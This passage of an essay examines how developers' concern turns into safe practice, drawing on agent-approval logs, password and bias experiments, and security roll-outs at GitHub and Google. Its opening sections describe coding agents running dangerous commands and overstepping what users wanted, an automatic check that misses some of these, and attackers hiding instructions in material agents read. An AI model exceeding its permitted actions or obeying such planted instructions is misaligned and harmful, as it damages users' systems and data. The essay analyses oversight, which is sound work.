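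Experienced users of Claude Code give the agent more freedom. Anthropic's study of autonomy found that people who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users have stopped checking each step and instead watch the work, ready to step in.

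That is a sensible way to supervise someone competent, and many of these users may be doing it, but the reasons for interrupting only partly support this explanation. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). People who interrupt for these reasons are mostly trying to get the job done, and an interruption comes too late if the agent has already sent a password to the wrong place. The trend may also partly reflect who keeps using the tool, since people who distrust it are less likely to reach their 750th session.

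### What the same profession says about trust

Developers sound more cautious in surveys than these records suggest. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 14,304 people chose the statement that best described their trust in AI output at work:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
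| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Don't trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, presents this as a large rise in trust since 2025. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* reported that 33% of respondents trusted the accuracy of AI-generated code that year. But the 2026 survey had different answer choices, including several kinds of conditional trust, so comparing the two results can't show whether trust rose. Our World in Data also points out that the respondents aren't a random sample of developers.

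Almost half of these developers say their trust depends on being able to check the result. A person who approves every Python command in advance has given up one chance to check. Both could be true of the same person, because a developer can let an agent write code without interruption, then read and test the code before anyone uses it. Checking afterward works well for mistakes in the code, but not for commands that take effect at once, which are what the permission requests were for.

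Developers may also limit the risk by choosing where they use AI. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 73% of people who used coding assistants or agents did so every day, but only 20% of those developing with AI used it to release, run or repair systems that customers rely on. If these answers are accurate, developers are most careful where a mistake would do the most harm. Counting approvals would miss this kind of care completely, because a command on a hobby project counts the same as one on a bank's servers.

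### When the default changed

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made an automatic check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. The check reviews the agent's riskier actions and blocks those that look dangerous, without asking the user each time. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment, compared with 13.6% for the testers. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 2.4% of those that used the automatic check and 6.3% of those where people approved actions themselves. This second comparison is weaker because users chose their own settings and may have been doing different work.

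Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, since the new setting lets its agents work for longer. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that asking people to approve every few steps doesn't make them safe, but points out that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries most about attackers who hide instructions in material the agent reads. Anthropic was also more cautious in its earlier post. It reported that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and acknowledged that the check could be a step backwards for anyone who reviews each action carefully.

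Judging by the logs, few people seem to work that way for long. For most users, the practical alternatives were to approve nearly everything or turn the requests off, and the new default probably protects them better than either. It also changes what future logs will measure, because a session that runs under the automatic check may reflect the developer's decision or just the default setting. Developers who had already chosen a different default may see one message inviting them to switch. The number who accept would be useful evidence of their motives, because someone who turned permission requests off only to avoid interruptions has little reason to refuse.

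## What experiments on developers show

Randomised experiments can reveal more than public records about why developers act as they do. Few involve AI developers (Deng and colleagues found only two among 161 studies of responsible AI). Much of the best evidence therefore comes from ordinary software security.

### Passwords that nobody asked to protect

If a website stores its users' passwords as plain text, anyone who steals the database can read them. Developers prevent this with a hash function, which turns each password into a string of characters that can't be converted back. When a user logs in, the site hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored string. A careful developer also adds a salt, a random value that differs for each user, so that an attacker can't look up the strings in a ready-made table.

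In *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (2018), Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues gave 40 computer science students at the University of Bonn up to eight hours to build a social network's registration page. All the students thought they had signed up for a study of programming tools. Half were also told to store the passwords securely. In developer experiments, telling participants that security or fairness is required is called an explicit instruction.

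Two of the 20 students without the instruction tried to protect the passwords, and neither handed in a secure solution. Fourteen of the 20 with the instruction tried, and 12 succeeded. The researchers counted any hash function as secure, even a weak one.

Lack of knowledge explains about half of the failures in the group without the instruction. Eight students didn't know that hashing and salting mattered, and two wrongly believed that their passwords were already safe. Of another eight who left security out, three said that getting the page to work mattered more, two said that security wasn't part of the task, and three knew that it was needed but didn't say why they left it out. The students gave these explanations afterwards, and some might have claimed to know about security because they were embarrassed that they didn't.

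The students could easily find the knowledge they lacked. The instruction contained no technical advice, but all 12 students who succeeded copied security code from websites. Students who had taken more security courses did no better, and neither did those who had stored passwords before, though a sample of 40 may be too small to show a difference.

Students also misjudged what they would have done without the instruction. Nine of the 14 instructed students who thought they had stored the passwords securely said they would have done so without being instructed. Only two of the 20 students who weren't instructed had tried to.

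### Whether people take more care for a real client

Of the 28 students who stored passwords insecurely, 15 said they would have protected them for a real employer. Their objection to the experiment was reasonable because no real users could be harmed.

Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, hired freelance developers without telling them the work was for research. In a trial run with the original task, a freelancer assumed he was doing a student's homework. The researchers then invented a start-up for sharing sports photos, gave it a website, and told freelancers that its developer had just left. They hired 43 people and left one out of the comparison because he suspected it was a study.

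Without the instruction, 4 of 21 freelancers sent a secure first version; with it, 13 of 21 did. The freelancers, who believed that real customers would use their code, did slightly better than the students, but most still didn't protect passwords unless asked. Freelancers may differ from the students in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the 15 students were wrong about themselves, but it does make their prediction hard to rely on. Freelancers were overconfident too. Thirty said they stored passwords securely even when nobody told them to, but 14 of them had just sent an insecure first version.

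The freelancer experiment may exaggerate the effect of the instruction because freelancers could turn the job down. When the description asked for security, 25 of 51 accepted, compared with 23 of 32 when it didn't. Developers who doubted their ability may have turned down the job that asked for security. The student experiment didn't have this problem, and the instruction made an even larger difference there.

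*Replication* (Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues, 2020) repeated the freelancer experiment but told participants it was research. Without the instruction, 5 of 21 freelancers submitted secure code, compared with 15 of 22 with it. Knowing about the research made no large difference, which is some reassurance about other experiments whose participants know they are being studied.

### What happened when the client asked again

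In the 2019 experiment, the researchers also wrote to 18 freelancers whose code stored passwords in plain text and asked them to store the passwords securely. All 18 changed their code, typically within about three hours. One called it "a piece of cake" and took ten minutes, and another asked for an extra €20.

Twelve of the 18 switched to a hash function. Three used encryption, which anyone who steals the key can reverse, and three used Base64, which rewrites text in a different set of characters and can be reversed without a key. The researchers were playing a client who knew little about security, so they accepted anything that looked scrambled. Including those who had used these insecure methods from the start, 14 of the 43 freelancers submitted insecure code that the client accepted.

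The client's request worked much like a gate, since the developer had to respond before the job was finished. It caught the most obvious failure but missed others because the person checking didn't know what to look for. Instructions were similarly limited, as developers could follow them and still do the work badly. Five of the 13 instructed freelancers whose first version counted as secure had used MD5, an outdated hash function, without a salt, and scored 1 out of 7 for security.

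Developers' views about who was responsible for security seem to have mattered as much as their knowledge of it. Ten freelancers said that security belonged in the client's requirements, and one who was asked to add it replied by asking where the requirements mentioned it. This is sensible for a small business, but it leaves users unprotected when the client doesn't know what to ask for.

### The same task with AI assistants

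An AI assistant might make the instruction unnecessary by suggesting secure code to people who never thought of it. *The AI tool can't make it any worse* (Yardim, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 test of this with 80 freelancers, randomly divided into four groups. The table shows how many in each group sent a secure first version, along with the earlier results.

| Participants | Secure without instruction | Secure with instruction |
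|---|---|---|
| Students | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Freelancers who thought the job was real | 4 of 21 | 13 of 21 |
| Freelancers who knew it was research | 5 of 21 | 15 of 22 |
| Freelancers in 2024, free to use AI | 4 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Freelancers in 2024, told to use AI | 2 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

Across all groups, 15% of developers protected passwords without being asked, and 68% did so when told to. Telling people to use AI didn't help on its own. Developers mostly asked the assistant for help getting the page to work, and they could easily ignore advice about anything else. In a smaller laboratory study of students by Yardim and colleagues, one participant received an answer from ChatGPT that recommended several changes, including a secure hash function. The student made all of them except the hashing.

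Most developers could protect passwords once somebody asked them to. In 2024, 32 of the 40 freelancers who hadn't received the security instruction submitted code that stored passwords in plain text. When asked to fix it, 28 of the 32 sent back a version with hashing. Of the 40 freelancers who had received the instruction at the start, 31 said they would have protected the passwords anyway, but only 6 of the 40 who hadn't received it did so.

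AI assistants may have helped people who were already trying to be secure, but the evidence is mixed. Among freelancers told both to use AI and to protect passwords, all 13 who used AI sent secure code at first, compared with one of the seven who didn't. But those seven had already ignored one instruction, so they may have read the task less carefully. In the group told only about security, AI users did about as well as the others, with 9 of 11 sending secure code compared with 7 of 9.

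The average security score of instructed freelancers' code also rose, from 2.2 out of 7 in 2019 to 4.0 in 2024. Yardim and colleagues credit AI for better scores, but instructed freelancers who were allowed to use AI and chose not to averaged 3.7. Different recruitment or better examples on the web could explain much of the improvement.

These results are better evidence of what developers ask for than of what current tools produce. The assistants of 2024 mostly answered questions and supplied pieces of code. A modern coding agent can write the whole registration page, and it may hash the passwords without being asked. The same caution applies to an earlier experiment that Yardim and colleagues describe, in which people using an OpenAI coding model that is now long out of date wrote less secure code and were more likely to think it secure.

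### When the task itself gives a reminder

Developers sometimes write secure code without being told to. In an online experiment by Yasemin Acar and colleagues, which Naiakshina and colleagues summarise in both of their papers, 307 users of the code-sharing site GitHub completed three short programming tasks. One was to fill in a function for storing a password. Nobody told them to make the storage secure, but 162 of them (53%) did.

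These volunteers were more experienced than the Bonn students, which may explain part of the difference. Their task also drew attention to the password, because they had a single function to complete and could see where the protection belonged. In the Bonn experiments, password storage was one detail in a day's work. If this contributed to the difference, a company could get part of the benefit of an instruction by making a safety check a separate task instead of expecting people to remember it while building something else.

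### Easier tools, warnings and example code

The student experiment at Bonn also compared two programming frameworks, which are collections of ready-made code. Spring had a built-in function for storing passwords securely, but developers had to find and choose to use it. With the other framework, they had to assemble the protection themselves.

Among students told to store passwords securely, 7 of 10 succeeded with Spring and 5 of 10 with the other framework. All seven successful Spring solutions scored 6 out of 7, while the other five ranged from 2 to 6. With so few people, these differences could be due to chance. Without the instruction, nobody succeeded with either framework. An easier tool seems to help people who are trying to store passwords securely, but a developer who never thinks about password security gains nothing from a function she has to switch on.

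Protection built into a tool doesn't depend on the developer adding it. In the 2019 freelancer study, developers who chose a hash function called bcrypt got a salt automatically. Of the 17 who used other functions that didn't require a salt, only three added one. The developers chose their own functions, so this wasn't a randomised comparison, but it is clear why those who chose bcrypt had a salt. Changes to defaults that affect whole populations of developers provide a much larger test.

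Ease of use can also push people towards worse protection. Two students in the 2023 laboratory study asked ChatGPT how to hash passwords, and it suggested bcrypt. Both wanted a method that needed no extra software, one of them after failing to install bcrypt. ChatGPT then offered a weaker method, which they pasted in. Both students had the motivation and the right advice, but a small inconvenience led them to use the weaker method.

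Other experiments tested software libraries for encryption and similar tasks. Acar and colleagues assigned Python programmers to one of five such libraries. Simpler libraries led to more secure code, but programmers also needed good documentation with plenty of examples. About a fifth of the working solutions were insecure, though the programmers who wrote them thought they were secure. A tool that is easy to use may therefore also need to warn people about their mistakes.

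Peter Leo Gorski and colleagues built such warnings into a library and tested them on 53 GitHub users. Naiakshina and colleagues report that 73% of those who wrote insecure code and received a warning with advice then improved it. Some might have improved it anyway, so the warning's effect is probably smaller. Still, a warning that appears while someone is writing the faulty line has clear advantages over a training course, because it concerns a problem they have now and explains how to fix it.

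Studies of example code seem to conflict. When Acar and colleagues gave 54 Android developers different sources of help, those limited to Stack Overflow wrote less secure code. In the Bonn study, every student who produced a secure solution had copied code from the web. One likely reason for the difference is that most of the Bonn students who copied password code had been told to look for secure methods. When a page offered several examples, they never chose the worst one. Copying may mostly help developers get what they are looking for, which includes security only if someone has told them to look for it.

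### An experiment on biased predictions

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell’Acqua and colleagues, 2020) reports the most relevant experiment on machine learning, which is larger and tests several remedies at once. The researchers recruited about 400 engineers, most from a machine-learning bootcamp at a large research university and 60 of them freelancers. Each had to build a model that predicted people's maths test scores from the kind of information on a job application, then apply it to 20,000 new people. The researchers could compare the resulting 8.2 million predictions with the people's real scores.

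The engineers learned from a sample of adults who had taken the test, and for most of them the sample was skewed. According to the plan that Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019), in *Biased Programmers?*, registered before the results were in, it favoured people who fitted stereotypes about who is good at maths, to the disadvantage of women. A model trained on such a sample will tend to underrate women in the wider population. The researchers assigned each engineer at random to one of four groups:

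- The comparison group received the skewed data and nothing else.
- A second group received representative data.
- A third received the skewed data and a short, non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- A fourth received the skewed data, the reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting for a skewed sample.

Within every group, the researchers also varied the rewards. Students needed different levels of accuracy to pass the assignment and could earn different amounts of extra credit, while freelancers competed for prizes. The researchers judged everyone on a representative population, so developers whose models underrated women would also lose marks or money.

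Better data reduced bias the most. About two-thirds of that reduction came directly from the data, and the rest came from engineers' extra effort. Those with representative data worked more hours and responded more strongly to the rewards. Cowgill and colleagues argue that people are more willing to put in another hour when the data are good because that hour achieves more.

This goes against Rasmussen's expectation that people use up any extra safety margin by working faster, because these engineers tried harder when they were given an easier problem. But their rewards depended on accuracy, and they got no bonus for finishing early.

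The reminder made predictions more accurate but did little to reduce bias. Suppose three women would each score 250 in the test and a model predicts 210, 230 and 250. Its predictions are 20 points too low on average. If it predicted 225, 230 and 235 instead, its errors would be less scattered and the largest would be smaller, but its predictions would still be 20 points too low on average. The reminder mainly produced this kind of improvement. The engineers may have become generally more careful without knowing how to correct the bias.

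The technical guide was meant to supply that knowledge, and engineers who understood it did reduce bias. But most didn't follow it, and the group as a whole built worse models than people who had received only the reminder. The reason isn't clear, but they may have spent time on an unfamiliar method and got it wrong.

Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities, or engineers with a low score on a test of unconscious gender bias built less biased models. None of these traits is a measure of concern about fairness, but the result is a reason not to assume that a team's attitudes will show up in its code. Two men's models tended to make similar errors, however, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's improved accuracy.

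### A code of ethics that made no visible difference

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) publishes a code of ethics that it intends as a basis for decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code affects decisions. They asked 63 students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer and to choose what they would do in 11 situations. Half read that the company was built on the ACM code and saw a short version of it. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards.

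The code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among either students or professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars detected emissions tests and polluted less during them. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code said they would build the cheating software, as did 21 of the 56 who hadn't.

But the comparison group had also read about strong ethical standards. The experiment therefore tested whether a detailed code adds anything to a general statement about ethics, and provides little evidence about the effect of mentioning ethics at all. With about 30 students and 50 professionals in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect. Studies in other fields have produced mixed results, and several found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code. Emerson Murphy-Hill, one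 of the researchers, told NC State (2018) that keeping the code up to date was still admirable.

Engineers may learn more from one well-known disaster than from a page of principles. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards had agreed to build the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. The researchers hadn't assigned this knowledge at random, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways. But the result fits Nahar and colleagues' finding that vivid stories helped practitioners notice harms.

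Arguments about ethics can also change decisions without reliably making them fairer. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020) showed business decision-makers different arguments about AI and fairness. People who read that bias in algorithms is inescapable were more likely to abandon AI and have staff review cases by hand, even when the AI reduced racial and gender disparities and when engineers could feasibly have improved it. Arguments that compared AI with existing practice had the opposite effect. The arguments may have influenced these managers because they could act on them with a single decision.

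### How the effects compare

The experiments measured different things, so only some of their results can go on the same scale.

| What changed | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Code of ethics | Choices in 11 imagined situations | No detectable difference |
| Reminder about bias | Predictions from skewed data | More accurate, but little less biased |
| Reminder and technical guide | Predictions from skewed data | Less biased if followed, but worse overall than the reminder alone |
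| Representative data | Predictions | Less biased, with a third of the gain coming through effort |
| Explicit instruction | Developers who hashed passwords | 15% without, 68% with |
| Framework with built-in protection | Students who hashed passwords | 5 of 10 rose to 7 of 10 with an instruction, 0 of 10 in both cases without |
| Warning with advice | Developers who improved insecure code | 73% of those warned |
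| Double pay | Freelancers who hashed passwords | 30% at €100, 50% at €200 |

Explicit instruction had the largest well-established effect on what developers built. It worked better than the code of ethics partly because it was specific. A developer told to "store the passwords securely" knows what the task is, while one told to avoid harm has to decide what work that requires. An instruction also comes from someone entitled to give it. A freelancer who receives one knows that the client wants security, will accept the time it takes and may check the result. This makes skipping the work riskier for her without changing how much she worries about users.

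The effect of pay is too uncertain to support a conclusion. The 2019 study's results are compatible with anything from a slight fall in security to a rise of nearly 50 percentage points when pay doubled. The study also didn't test paying for security, since freelancers received the same amount for secure and insecure code. Cowgill and colleagues' rewards were better targeted because biased predictions lowered the engineers' scores. The stronger response among engineers with good data suggests that rewards work best when people have the means to earn them.

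These remedies may also depend on one another. Built-in protection helped only students who had been told to use it, if it helped at all, and developers who were told to add protection often chose an outdated method that worked poorly. So an instruction combined with a tool that makes the secure method easy should do better than either alone. The Bonn results suggest this, but the groups of ten were too small to establish it.

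### How far the results carry over to AI safety

The password results are consistent across several samples, but they come from overlapping research teams that used much the same task. In *Code Reviewing as Methodology for Online Security Studies with Developers*, Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2021) asked developers to review code instead of writing it. The instruction again made participants significantly more aware of security. This supports the password results, though noticing a problem in someone else's code takes less effort than fixing your own.

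Recruitment is a persistent weakness of these experiments. Acar and colleagues invited 23,661 GitHub users to their study, and 315 finished it. The people who volunteer may enjoy programming puzzles or need the money. After five years of experiments, Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith (2022) drew up six recommendations for such research, because researchers knew far more about how to study ordinary computer users than developers.

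The experimental tasks also leave out much of what interviewees said held them back. The tasks lasted from under an hour to a few days, and no participant had to persuade a manager, delay colleagues or risk a promotion. The instruction came from the client or researcher, who had already decided that security was worth the time. In a company, the same instruction might come from an ethics specialist with no authority over the launch date, and an engineer could reasonably treat it as a suggestion.

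An instruction may also have less effect when it is one of many. The freelancers received one security requirement in a short description, but an engineer at a large company may have dozens. Anthropic's testers became less likely to refuse a dangerous command as the number of approval requests grew. An experiment that gave developers 40 requirements and measured how many they met would be closer to ordinary corporate work.

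None of these experiments concerned catastrophic risk, where the harm is larger and solutions are harder to find and check. The Bonn researchers knew what a secure solution looked like and could check for one by reading the code. They could ask for it in one sentence, and any developer with a web browser could find out how to do it. An engineer can also be told in one sentence to make sure that an advanced model won't deceive its users, but she can't copy a finished solution from a website, and her manager has no equally simple way to check whether she succeeded.

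## How security practices spread among software developers

Software developers have long said that security is important while neglecting it, so security is the closest precedent for the gap between concern and practice in AI. The password experiments showed this neglect in one small task. Several large organisations have also changed how thousands of developers work and published figures on the results, though most of the figures come from the organisations themselves, which have a reason to report success.

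### Requiring a second login step

Someone who steals a developer's password can add malicious code to software that millions of people use. Two-factor authentication (2FA) prevents the password alone from being enough by requiring a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from the developer's phone. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, offered 2FA as an option for years. Setting it up takes minutes, and few groups know more about stolen passwords than developers do. But according to GitHub's *Software security starts with the developer*, about 16.5% of its active users had turned it on by May 2022, along with about 6.4% of users of npm, a library of JavaScript packages that GitHub owns.

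GitHub announced that everyone who contributed code would need two-factor authentication (2FA) by the end of 2023. npm had already started requiring it from the maintainers of its 100 most popular packages, and the top 500 came next. PyPI, the main library of Python packages, also began with its most downloaded projects, then extended the rule to everyone who managed a project. GitHub's *Raising the bar for software security* (2022) sets out groups of users based on how much harm someone could do with their accounts, including people who published packages and people who administered an organisation's code. GitHub began enrolling people in March 2023. According to its *Raising the bar for software security* (2023), each person had 45 days to set up 2FA and could then delay it for another week, after which GitHub restricted the account.

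Nearly 95% of the contributors whom GitHub required to use two-factor authentication (2FA) in 2023 enrolled, according to its *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024). Use of 2FA rose by 54% among all active contributors, including many whom the rule didn't yet cover. That is a relative increase, so if 20 in every 100 had used it before, about 31 would afterwards. The requirement worked on the people it covered, but the figures don't show whether anyone else adopted 2FA because of their example.

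Support requests about 2FA fell by a third even though more people were using it, and account recovery requests that needed a lot of staff time fell by 54%. GitHub credits better support processes and the research and design work it did before the roll-out. For example, 28 days after people set up 2FA, the site asked them to confirm that it still worked, which helped 25% of users correct their settings before they lost access.

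GitHub reported enrolments and support requests but gave no figure for stolen accounts. People could also meet the requirement with the weakest method, a code sent by text message. Google cites research that found these codes blocked all automated attacks and 99% of mass phishing, but only 66% of attacks aimed at a particular person. GitHub designed its sign-up pages to steer people towards stronger methods, and the share using text messages fell by almost 25% in a year.

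Since 2021, Google has turned on two-factor authentication by default for more than 400 million personal accounts whose owners had already supplied a phone number or something similar. GitHub could not have relied on a default alone, because each developer had to do something before two-factor authentication could be turned on.

### Writing new Android code in a safer language

Much of Google's Android operating system is written in C and C++. In these languages, a small mistake can let a program read or overwrite memory it should not access, and attackers can use such memory-safety flaws to take over a device. These flaws account for about two thirds of the vulnerabilities in software written in such languages. Rust is a newer language that gives programmers similar control over memory. Its compiler, which turns code into a program a computer can run, rejects most code with such mistakes.

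Google mostly left Android's old code alone and concentrated on writing new code in Rust. This can work because flaws disappear over time as people fix them or replace the code around them. Google (2024) describes the decline as exponential. If λ is the average lifetime of a flaw in years, the share of today's flaws that remain after t years is

e^(−t/λ)

Suppose that half of all flaws disappear every two years. A system starts with 1,000 of them, and a team that writes only C++ adds 500 new ones in each two-year period. If Rust code adds none, the totals are:

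| New code | Start | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in C++ | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Half in Rust | 1,000 | 750 | 625 | 563 |
| All in Rust | 1,000 | 500 | 250 | 125 |

Android followed this pattern. Memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of its vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, then below 20% for the first time in 2025 (Vander Stoep, 2025, *Rust in Android*). The number of these flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so their share didn't shrink just because other flaws became more common. Google's developers were still adding far more C++ than Rust in 2022, and Rust moved only slightly ahead in 2025.

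Vander Stoep concludes that developing in Rust is now faster as well as safer. Compared with C++ changes of similar size, Rust changes need about 20% fewer revisions and spend about 25% less time in review. Developers also undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often.

The comparison uses overlapping groups of Google engineers, but nobody assigned the work at random. Developers may have used Rust for new components and C++ for repairs to tangled old ones, which are harder to review. Rust's advantage in review time also grew considerably between 2023 and 2024, and Vander Stoep suspects this was because the team had become more expert. The first Rust users probably gained less speed, and Google says it adopted the language for security. Concern about flaws may therefore have been necessary to start a change that later had other benefits.

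Rust's guarantee has limits. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things that the compiler doesn't fully check. Even so, Google found one potential memory-safety flaw in about 5 million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. Its C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 such flaws per million lines. People have had less time to find flaws in the newer Rust code, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference. *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (Bae, 2026) reports that Microsoft researchers also found memory-safety bugs in Rust's standard libraries, some of which a developer could trigger with ordinary "safe" code.

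AI is changing how quickly people discover and exploit vulnerabilities, according to Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). Android's November 2026 update alone fixed more than 200 vulnerabilities (Arghire, *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*, 2026), so the 2025 share may already be out of date. But AI also makes it more practical to replace old code. Google used it to translate an old image-processing library from C to Rust, according to InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026). The new version ran as fast as the old one, though people still had to oversee the translation.

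### Web code that won't build if it is unsafe

If a website displays a visitor's search term without checking it, an attacker can create a link whose search term contains code. The code runs in the browser of anyone who clicks the link and can read whatever the site lets that person see. Security specialists call this cross-site scripting (XSS) and have known about it since the late 1990s.

The usual remedies were to train developers and inspect their code. Kern (2025) argues in *Safe Coding* that these methods have not reduced flaws like this one to an acceptable level, because developers have too many chances to make a mistake in a large program. Expert reviewers also miss flaws, and Google points out that they may prefer looking for new kinds of attack to reading hundreds of page templates.

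Wang, Bangert and Kern, in *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile*, describe how Google took most of this work away from individual engineers:

1. The compiler rejects commands that could run a stranger's text as code.
2. Google supplies replacement commands that accept only text marked as safe.
3. Developers can create such text only in approved ways, such as writing it into the program themselves or passing it through a filter that removes code.
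4. Anyone who needs to do something else asks a security specialist for an exemption.

A few teams used the system voluntarily at first. In early 2018 Google began requiring the checks for all its JavaScript, but automatically exempted existing code, because making engineers rewrite it would have delayed too much other work. When the compiler rejected code, it suggested a correction when it could and showed the developer where to get help.

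The checks took little of the specialists' time. Over five months from October 2018, the specialists received fewer than eight exemption requests a week on average. Developers' questions soon settled at about one a week, while engineers were submitting about 10,000 changes involving JavaScript. By the end of 2020, less than 1% of Google's JavaScript files had an exemption.

In one busy product, people found ten XSS flaws of the relevant type in the year before the team adopted the system, two in the year of the change and one in the year after. The company-wide evidence is more persuasive, because these numbers are small and the team was one of the keenest early users. Across the company, XSS made up a shrinking share of the serious flaws outsiders reported, and a growing share of the remaining XSS flaws were in exempted old code, even though the amount of that code was falling. If something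 else, such as safer browsers, had caused most of the improvement, old code should have benefited too.

Google reports in its 2024 overview that hundreds of web applications built with these protections had together averaged less than one XSS report a year over three years. In 2013 it began using the same approach against SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into a database request, and it had found no such flaw in hundreds of applications in the decade since.

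An engineer who uses these tools doesn't have to worry about XSS, or even know what it is. Google's *Tackling cybersecurity vulnerabilities through Secure by Design* argues that responsibility for security belongs with the tools and systems developers work in rather than with the developer. This also avoids the problem in the password experiments, where freelancers waited for the client to mention security. But the system does little to stop someone who wants to get around it. Wang and colleagues show a two-line trick that defeats the compiler's check, and they rely on code reviewers to notice such code.

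Other organisations may find this harder. Wang and colleagues list four things that made it easier at Google: compulsory code review, a single repository for the company's code, named owners for important files, and one system for building everything. A start-up might have one or two of these, and independent open-source projects can't impose a common system on each other.

### Why developers ignore other security tools

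Many security tools only give advice. *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (Johnson et al., 2013) reports interviews with 20 developers about programs that scan code for likely mistakes. All 20 thought the tools were useful, but false alarms and poorly presented warnings discouraged their use.

False alarms can make a useful security scanner too time-consuming to use. Suppose a scan produces 100 warnings and each takes 15 minutes to check, or 25 hours in total. A developer who checks them all spends half an hour for each real flaw if 50 of the warnings are real, but five hours if only five are. A developer who stops reading the warnings in the second case may care about security as much as one who keeps reading them in the first.

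Developers also took warnings more seriously when the warnings appeared during the normal steps of writing and building code, according to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski et al., 2018). They paid much less attention to a separate list of problems in finished code. Wang and colleagues cite similar research and give a likely reason: the developer has moved on to another task by the time a late warning arrives.

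In *Social Influences on Secure Development Tool Adoption*, Xiao, Witschey and Murphy-Hill (2014) interviewed 42 professional developers and found that whether they adopted security tools depended on their social surroundings, including what their peers used and what company policy required. Some trusted well-known developers on the internet as much as their colleagues. This fits Rogers's account of prevention, since a developer who can't see a tool preventing attacks has to rely on someone else's word. But interviews can't show how much peers change behaviour, because careful developers may also choose careful employers.

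Training can change what developers do for a while without changing how their team works. For *Can Security Become a Routine?*, Poller and colleagues (2017) followed a software group that had its product tested by security consultants, who showed the developers what they had found and trained them. This motivated the developers to deal with security problems, but security did not become part of the group's routine. A study of one group can't show how often that happens, but Rasmussen's account of safety campaigns would predict this result.

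Google also ran a three-week campaign in October 2018 that encouraged engineers to remove unsafe web code from old projects. Questions to the specialists rose sharply, then fell back. In this case, though, the compiler kept rejecting new unsafe code after the campaign ended, so the gains didn't depend on people staying interested.

### Where AI risk differs

Kern calls a program safe only in relation to a stated set of bad behaviours, and only if no possible run produces any of them. Google could meet this definition for XSS because its specialists could read the technical standards for web pages and list the commands that might run an attacker's text. Nobody can write a similar list for a model that might deceive its users, because the behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers and there is no forbidden command for a compiler to find. Testing the model on many examples can reveal faults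 but can't prove that there are none, as the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra observed of ordinary software.

Developers also get better feedback on security than on AI risk. Google pays outsiders who report flaws, so it could count reported flaws before and after the change. Teams that try to prevent rare or future AI harms may have no incidents to count. Security failures also become visible when criminals exploit them and do serious harm to victims, but a biased hiring model can go unnoticed because rejected applicants rarely learn why.

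But security specialists didn't start with all these advantages. About two decades passed between the discovery of XSS and Google's company-wide checks, and in that time someone had to identify the dangerous commands and build replacements for developers to use. Some AI risks that have no agreed test today may become easier to check after similar work. The delay is also a warning that people can understand a flaw well for many years before they have a dependable remedy.

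The security approach already suits risks that depend on what an AI system can reach. In the invented case, the engineer's company could restrict the model's connection to the customer database to the logged-in customer's records. An attacker might still get the model to request someone else's address, but the connection would not return it. A fixed limit on refunds would work the same way, as safetensors does for model files. None of these measures would stop a model from giving the customer bad advice.

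Parts of the roll-outs should also work for risks that are harder to define. GitHub and Google both made the safer option easier before they required it, and their support figures suggest that this preparation helped. GitHub and npm also started with the accounts whose theft could do the most harm. An AI company could likewise first require a new check for the models with the most users or the widest permissions. It would also need someone qualified to judge requests for exemptions, since any general rule will sometimes block legitimate work.

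Exempting old work is riskier to copy. It helped Google because gradually reducing the number of flaws was an improvement, even though attackers could still exploit those that remained. A falling average is less reassuring for a company worried about a single irreversible failure if its most dangerous model is exempt.

How well a requirement works depends on how reliably compliance can be checked. GitHub could tell whether someone had set up 2FA, and Google's compiler could detect a forbidden command. If a company requires engineers' models to pass a deception test that doesn't work well, the models may pass and managers may worry less than they should. Where no good test exists, funding the development of one may achieve more than requiring every team to run the current version.

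These roll-outs also suggest looking for the effects of concern beyond the worried person's own code. At Google, a small group of worried specialists changed the code of tens of thousands of engineers because they could change the compiler everyone else had to use. Most of those engineers didn't need to become more worried themselves. A survey that compared each engineer's concern with the safety of their code could therefore have found no connection, even though concern had caused the improvement.

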